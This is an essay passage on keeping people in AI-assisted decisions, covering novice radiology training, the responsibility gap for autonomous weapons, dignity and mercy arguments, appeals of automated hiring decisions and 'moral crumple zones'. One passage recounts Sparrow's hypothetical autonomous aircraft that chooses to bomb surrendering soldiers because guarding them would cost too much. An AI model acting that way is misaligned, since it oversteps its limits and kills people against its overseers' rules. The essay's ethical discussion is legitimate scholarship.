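Two field experiments with beginners suggest the opposite. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, taught medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first experiment, some had AI predictions during training, some while diagnosing practice cases, some during both and some during neither. Precision is the share of their cancer diagnoses that were right, and recall is the share of actual cancers they caught.

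| AI in training | AI in practice | Accuracy | Precision, compared with no AI | Recall, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% | – | – |
| No | Yes | 75% | +15 points | −9 points |
| Yes | No | 71% | +5 points | −5 points |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | +16 points | +5 points |

Novices who trained with AI and then worked alone were three points more accurate than those who never had it, so they had learned something they could use without it. But they may also have missed more cancers, though chance could explain both five-point differences in recall. Using AI only in practice clearly made novices miss more cancers, even though their overall accuracy rose.

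The experiment also shows how training can change *q*. When the AI was right, novices who had trained with it rejected its prediction 16% of the time, compared with 23% for those who first saw it in practice. When the AI was wrong, both groups rejected its prediction about two-thirds of the time. These figures and the accuracy scores together imply that the AI alone was right in roughly 83% of cases. Overrides would then have been right about 37% of the time for novices who trained without the AI and 45% for those who trained with it. Training with the AI brought novices close to the break-even point, but the AI alone would probably still have done slightly better.

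In the second experiment, one group used AI for the first 15 of 30 practice cases and then worked without it. On the last 15 cases, they were ten points more accurate than novices who had never used AI, and they caught more cancers. They also shared fewer errors with each other, unlike the veterinary radiologists, whose opinions became more alike when they saw the AI's results immediately.

The colonoscopy and lung cancer results are compatible. The Polish doctors already had the skill and could leave some of the looking to the software, while the novices had much to learn and got a mostly correct prediction to compare with each scan. The novices benefited, He and colleagues think, because they still had to work out the diagnosis themselves. The experiments with novices were short, so they can't show what happens after a year of relying on the AI.

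If skill fades without practice, a clinic can schedule some of its work without AI. Suppose AI raises the adenoma detection rate by six percentage points. Doing one procedure in ten without it would lower the clinic's average by 0.6 points. That loss may be worthwhile if it keeps doctors able to work when the system fails, though it's unclear whether one procedure in ten is enough practice. Radiologists can avoid even this loss by practising on old scans with known results.

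Selective routing makes such practice more important. A radiologist who sees only the scans the AI flags as suspicious gets little experience with ordinary ones, and a trainee may never get much. The hospital will still need people who can judge both kinds when it tests a new version of the software or suspects that the current one has started missing cancers.

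## Are there reasons other than accuracy to keep a person at a stage?

Suppose software became more accurate than people at every stage, even in the rare cases where a mistake is disastrous. A radiologist or an officer who overrode it would then usually make the result worse, but many people would still object to letting it decide alone. They might want somebody to answer for a death, think a machine should never choose who dies, or want a person to listen when they disagree with a decision. These objections are reasons to keep people at different stages, but they give little support to the common arrangement in which someone approves whatever the software recommends.

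### Who answers for a wrongful death?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The machine hasn't malfunctioned or mistaken them for someone else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, but Sparrow finds nobody to charge here:

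- **The programmers** built a system that learns from experience, so they can't predict or control all its choices. Unless they were negligent, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- **The commanding officer** is responsible for where an artillery shell lands, having accepted the risk by firing. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders don't determine whom it attacks.
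- **The machine** can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks that an army owes its enemies at least the respect of accepting responsibility for killing them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The army could still blame the officer, but that would be unfair. Even if greater accuracy made such deaths rarer, the argument would still apply to each one.

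Sparrow accepts that having an officer approve every attack would solve the problem for a while, but he expects the speed of combat to force people out of the decision. He also sees a version of the problem when a person makes the final decision but relies on software for the facts. If a fighter pilot's display wrongly labels an aircraft as hostile, it isn't clear that the pilot is to blame for shooting it down. His argument therefore supports having a person who can verify the identification, not just approve the attack.

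The main reply is Simpson and Müller's *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). Sparrow had compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices but can't bear full responsibility for them. Simpson and Müller point out that Joseph Kony and his lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children whom their Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed. Similarly, someone who lets a learner drive unsupervised is responsible if the learner crashes. Commanders and politicians who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon would likewise be responsible for what it does.

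That comparison works best for incompetent machines. Deploying one that is more reliable than a soldier isn't obviously negligent, so Simpson and Müller add a second part to the reply, taken from engineering. A bridge has a required level of reliability, set by weighing the cost of a stronger bridge against the danger of a weaker one. The builder is to blame if the bridge collapses because he put too much sand in the concrete, but there may be nobody to blame if a sound bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years. Similarly, a drug company is responsible for the side effects of a drug it knows can cause harm, but it isn't to blame if they stay within an acceptable rate.

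They accept that autonomous weapons would sometimes cause deaths for which nobody deserves blame. They think it matters more whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, and they want governments to regulate the weapons on that basis.

This is a good answer to Sparrow, but it still requires a person at goal selection. If an army accepts one wrongful strike in 1,000, somebody has to decide that this rate is low enough and that the people living near the targets are not bearing an unfair share of the danger. It is fair to hold that person responsible for the result. A victim's relatives, though, can learn why the army accepted the risk but perhaps not why the machine selected that victim.

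Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an automated weapon does, which they call a "blank check". Blaming that person is then less unfair, because they agreed to it. But a minister who accepts responsibility without any power to restrict the weapon is only a willing scapegoat.

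In *We Shot the Wrong People*, the American officer Ray Ramos (2026) describes taking responsibility for a mistake he made at the approval stage. He was leading a Ranger platoon through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

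Ramos relied on other people's observations, much as Sparrow's pilot relies on a display. But Ramos was on the ridge with those people, knew how far to trust them and could have told them to wait. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, and objects only to letting it make the decision.

### Dignity and mercy

Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argued in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017) that fully autonomous weapons would be wrong even if they chose targets better than people do. He reasoned that a machine doesn't understand what a life is worth, so a person it selects becomes merely an object to destroy.

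Heyns compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty. Many people think a law violates the right to life if it forces judges to sentence everyone who meets certain criteria to death, because nobody considers whether each particular person should die. The programmer of an autonomous weapon also decides in advance, without knowing the circumstances. Heyns would keep human judges for similar reasons, even if lawyers couldn't tell a computer's rulings from a human's.

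Part of Heyns's argument is about mercy. At present an attack has to be lawful, and a person must also think it is warranted. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler could have shot down a damaged Allied bomber, but he escorted it to safety. A machine that attacks every lawful target would remove the possibility of such mercy, and with it a victim's hope of appealing to the enemy's humanity. Heyns asks for human deliberation somewhere in the decisions that lead to an attack, not necessarily before every shot. This supports having a person at the target stage to consider the particular people in danger, though a missile could still carry out the decision.

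Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, doubts that dignity can distinguish autonomous weapons from other weapons. In *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018), an article for the ICRC's blog, she points out that a long-range missile also ends a person's ability to make choices. If the insult lay in being killed by something with a lower status than a human being, a deadly virus would violate its victim's dignity too, which seems wrong.

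Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, tried to defend the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons by arguing that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy fighters. A reply in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), considers this difference illusory. Artillery shells are accepted weapons, and they do not seem to convey respect either.

The appeal to mercy is harder to dismiss, because a person who aims a missile can decide not to fire it. The review *Bez prawa do litości* ("No right to mercy", 2020) concludes that this is the only dignity argument against autonomous weapons that is both valid and distinct from other objections, but that it is too weak to justify a global ban.

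Human decisions may cause more deaths than mercy prevents. Suppose soldiers attacking a village would kill 20 civilians by mistake, while machines would kill five. Even if the soldiers spared three enemy fighters whom they could lawfully have killed, using soldiers would lead to 12 more deaths. Leonard Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, argues that respect for dignity may permit or even require an army to use machines if they distinguish civilians from fighters better than the available soldiers do. Civilians have chosen not to fight, and an army that fails to tell them from fighters disregards that choice.

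Heyns would answer that limits on force are not "simply a numbers game". That is a lot to ask of the 15 civilians who would otherwise have lived, and they might well prefer the machine. An enemy fighter has less reason to prefer it, since better targeting only makes the fighter more likely to be lawfully killed. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* makes the related point that arguments about protecting civilians imply that attacking fighters with these weapons is acceptable. An army could program a machine to spare some lawful targets, such as damaged aircraft. That wouldn't be mercy in Heyns's sense, but it could have saved the bomber's crew.

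### A second look

Unlike a military target, a patient or a job applicant can appeal a decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people accept decisions when they can question them and get "a credible second look". It draws on the work of psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that acceptance depends on having a voice, neutral and respectful treatment, and an explanation that makes sense. It proposes requiring reviewers to respond to substantial points and keeping a public register of what appeals achieved and which rules changed as a result.

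An explanation alone may do little to help someone challenge a decision. Suppose hiring software rejects a nurse because it wrongly records her licence as expired. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes several ways a challenge like hers could fail. She may never learn the reason, or she may learn it but be unable to see the record and disprove it. She may have proof but nowhere to send it. Or she may reach a reviewer who has no standards to follow and can ignore her. Research and regulation have mostly dealt with the first problem.

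Putting a person in charge of the original decision can make it harder to challenge. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the nurse would then also need to know what the recruiter did with the software's recommendation, because the recruiter might have noticed the mistake and rejected her for another reason. The paper suggests that evidence of a serious possibility of error should be enough to trigger a review, even if it isn't enough to overturn the decision. A copy of the nurse's current licence would meet that standard.

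This argument supports having a person hear appeals after the decision, while the employer can still change it. That takes much less work than approving every case. If software rejects 400 applicants and 5% of them appeal, a recruiter who spends half an hour on each appeal needs ten hours. But some people with good grounds won't appeal, so appeals can't replace checking a sample of the rejected applications. In medicine, a person should hear the patient before treatment, because a doctor can't undo an operation and the patient may have different priorities.

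If software were also better at judging appeals, the case for a human reviewer would depend on whether people value being heard by a person for its own sake.

### What do the people affected want?

In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults, published in 2023, 71% opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions and 7% were in favour. Yet 47% thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants the same way, and 15% thought it would be worse. The opposition therefore can't come only from a fear of unequal treatment.

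Applicants seem to mind AI less when it only gathers information. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, most applicants who were given a choice picked the AI interviewer, but recruiters still made the hiring decisions.

A similar pattern appears in medicine. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would do it, compared with 26% when a computer would, although the researchers described the two as equally accurate. In another of their experiments, the reluctance disappeared if the AI only supported a doctor's decision. The researchers thought people feared that a machine would overlook what was unusual about them. If so, some of the reluctance is about accuracy, and it might fade as patients see the machine handle unusual cases well.

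*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) addresses this question with a conjoint experiment, which measures how much people value each feature of a process by having them choose between versions of it. The researchers predicted that job seekers would value an appeal, or the right to opt out of AI, more when a person was already involved, because someone with authority could act on it. But an appeal might instead matter most to someone whose application no human had read. The researchers also expected a bias audit to rank below human involvement, an appeal or an opt-out, because an audit doesn't give the individual's application another review. New York City's hiring law guarantees the audit but none of the other three.

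Public opinion is also mostly against autonomous weapons. An Ipsos poll in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021, found that 61% opposed them and 21% supported them. Of the opponents, 66% said machines should not be allowed to kill and 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable. But in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to support such weapons when told they would protect American troops. These polls don't show whether civilians in a war zone would accept more mistakes in return for having a person decide.

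### The moral crumple zone

A person kept at a stage to take responsibility may end up only taking the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. It compares them to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming them protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it.

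One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about the recurring blockage that led to the accident and had kept the reactor running.

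In another case, a self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to determine what she was or that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had switched off the automatic emergency braking and relied on its backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. Vasquez received three years' probation, and prosecutors declined to charge Uber.

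Investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the main cause of the crash, and the authorities say she was streaming a television programme, which her lawyers dispute. But the investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. As Elish argues, people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine that normally works, so the job itself made a failure likely.

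The same can happen to people who approve AI recommendations. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who is blamed for not catching a chatbot's dangerous advice about a drug. The commander in The Cove's ninety-second scenario must likewise answer for software that someone else built and the commander can't fully audit.

Suppose an officer reviews 300 recommended strikes a day, of which 0.5% are wrong. A careless officer who catches none of the errors will approve an average of 1.5 wrongful strikes a day, and a careful one who has time to catch a third of them will still approve one. Both will soon have approved a wrongful killing, so who takes the blame depends mainly on who was on duty. Meanwhile, the people who set the pace or bought the software can say that an officer approved every strike.

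Software that limits a person's options may not shift responsibility to its makers either. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations, while an AI left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. The number of options made no difference to how responsible the participants held the AI or its developer. The researchers recommend giving overseers the knowledge and influence over events that moral responsibility requires.

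Sparrow wanted someone we could fairly hold responsible, and Heyns wanted someone to think about the person in danger. An officer can meet these demands only with time to think, access to the evidence behind the recommendation, and the authority to refuse without being punished for slowing things down. Making the officer formally responsible doesn't provide any of these conditions. It may not even make people more careful, since it didn't improve physicians' accuracy in Liu and Wu's trial. If an army can't provide these conditions, it would be more honest to remove the signature and hold the commander who set the machine's limits responsible for what it does.
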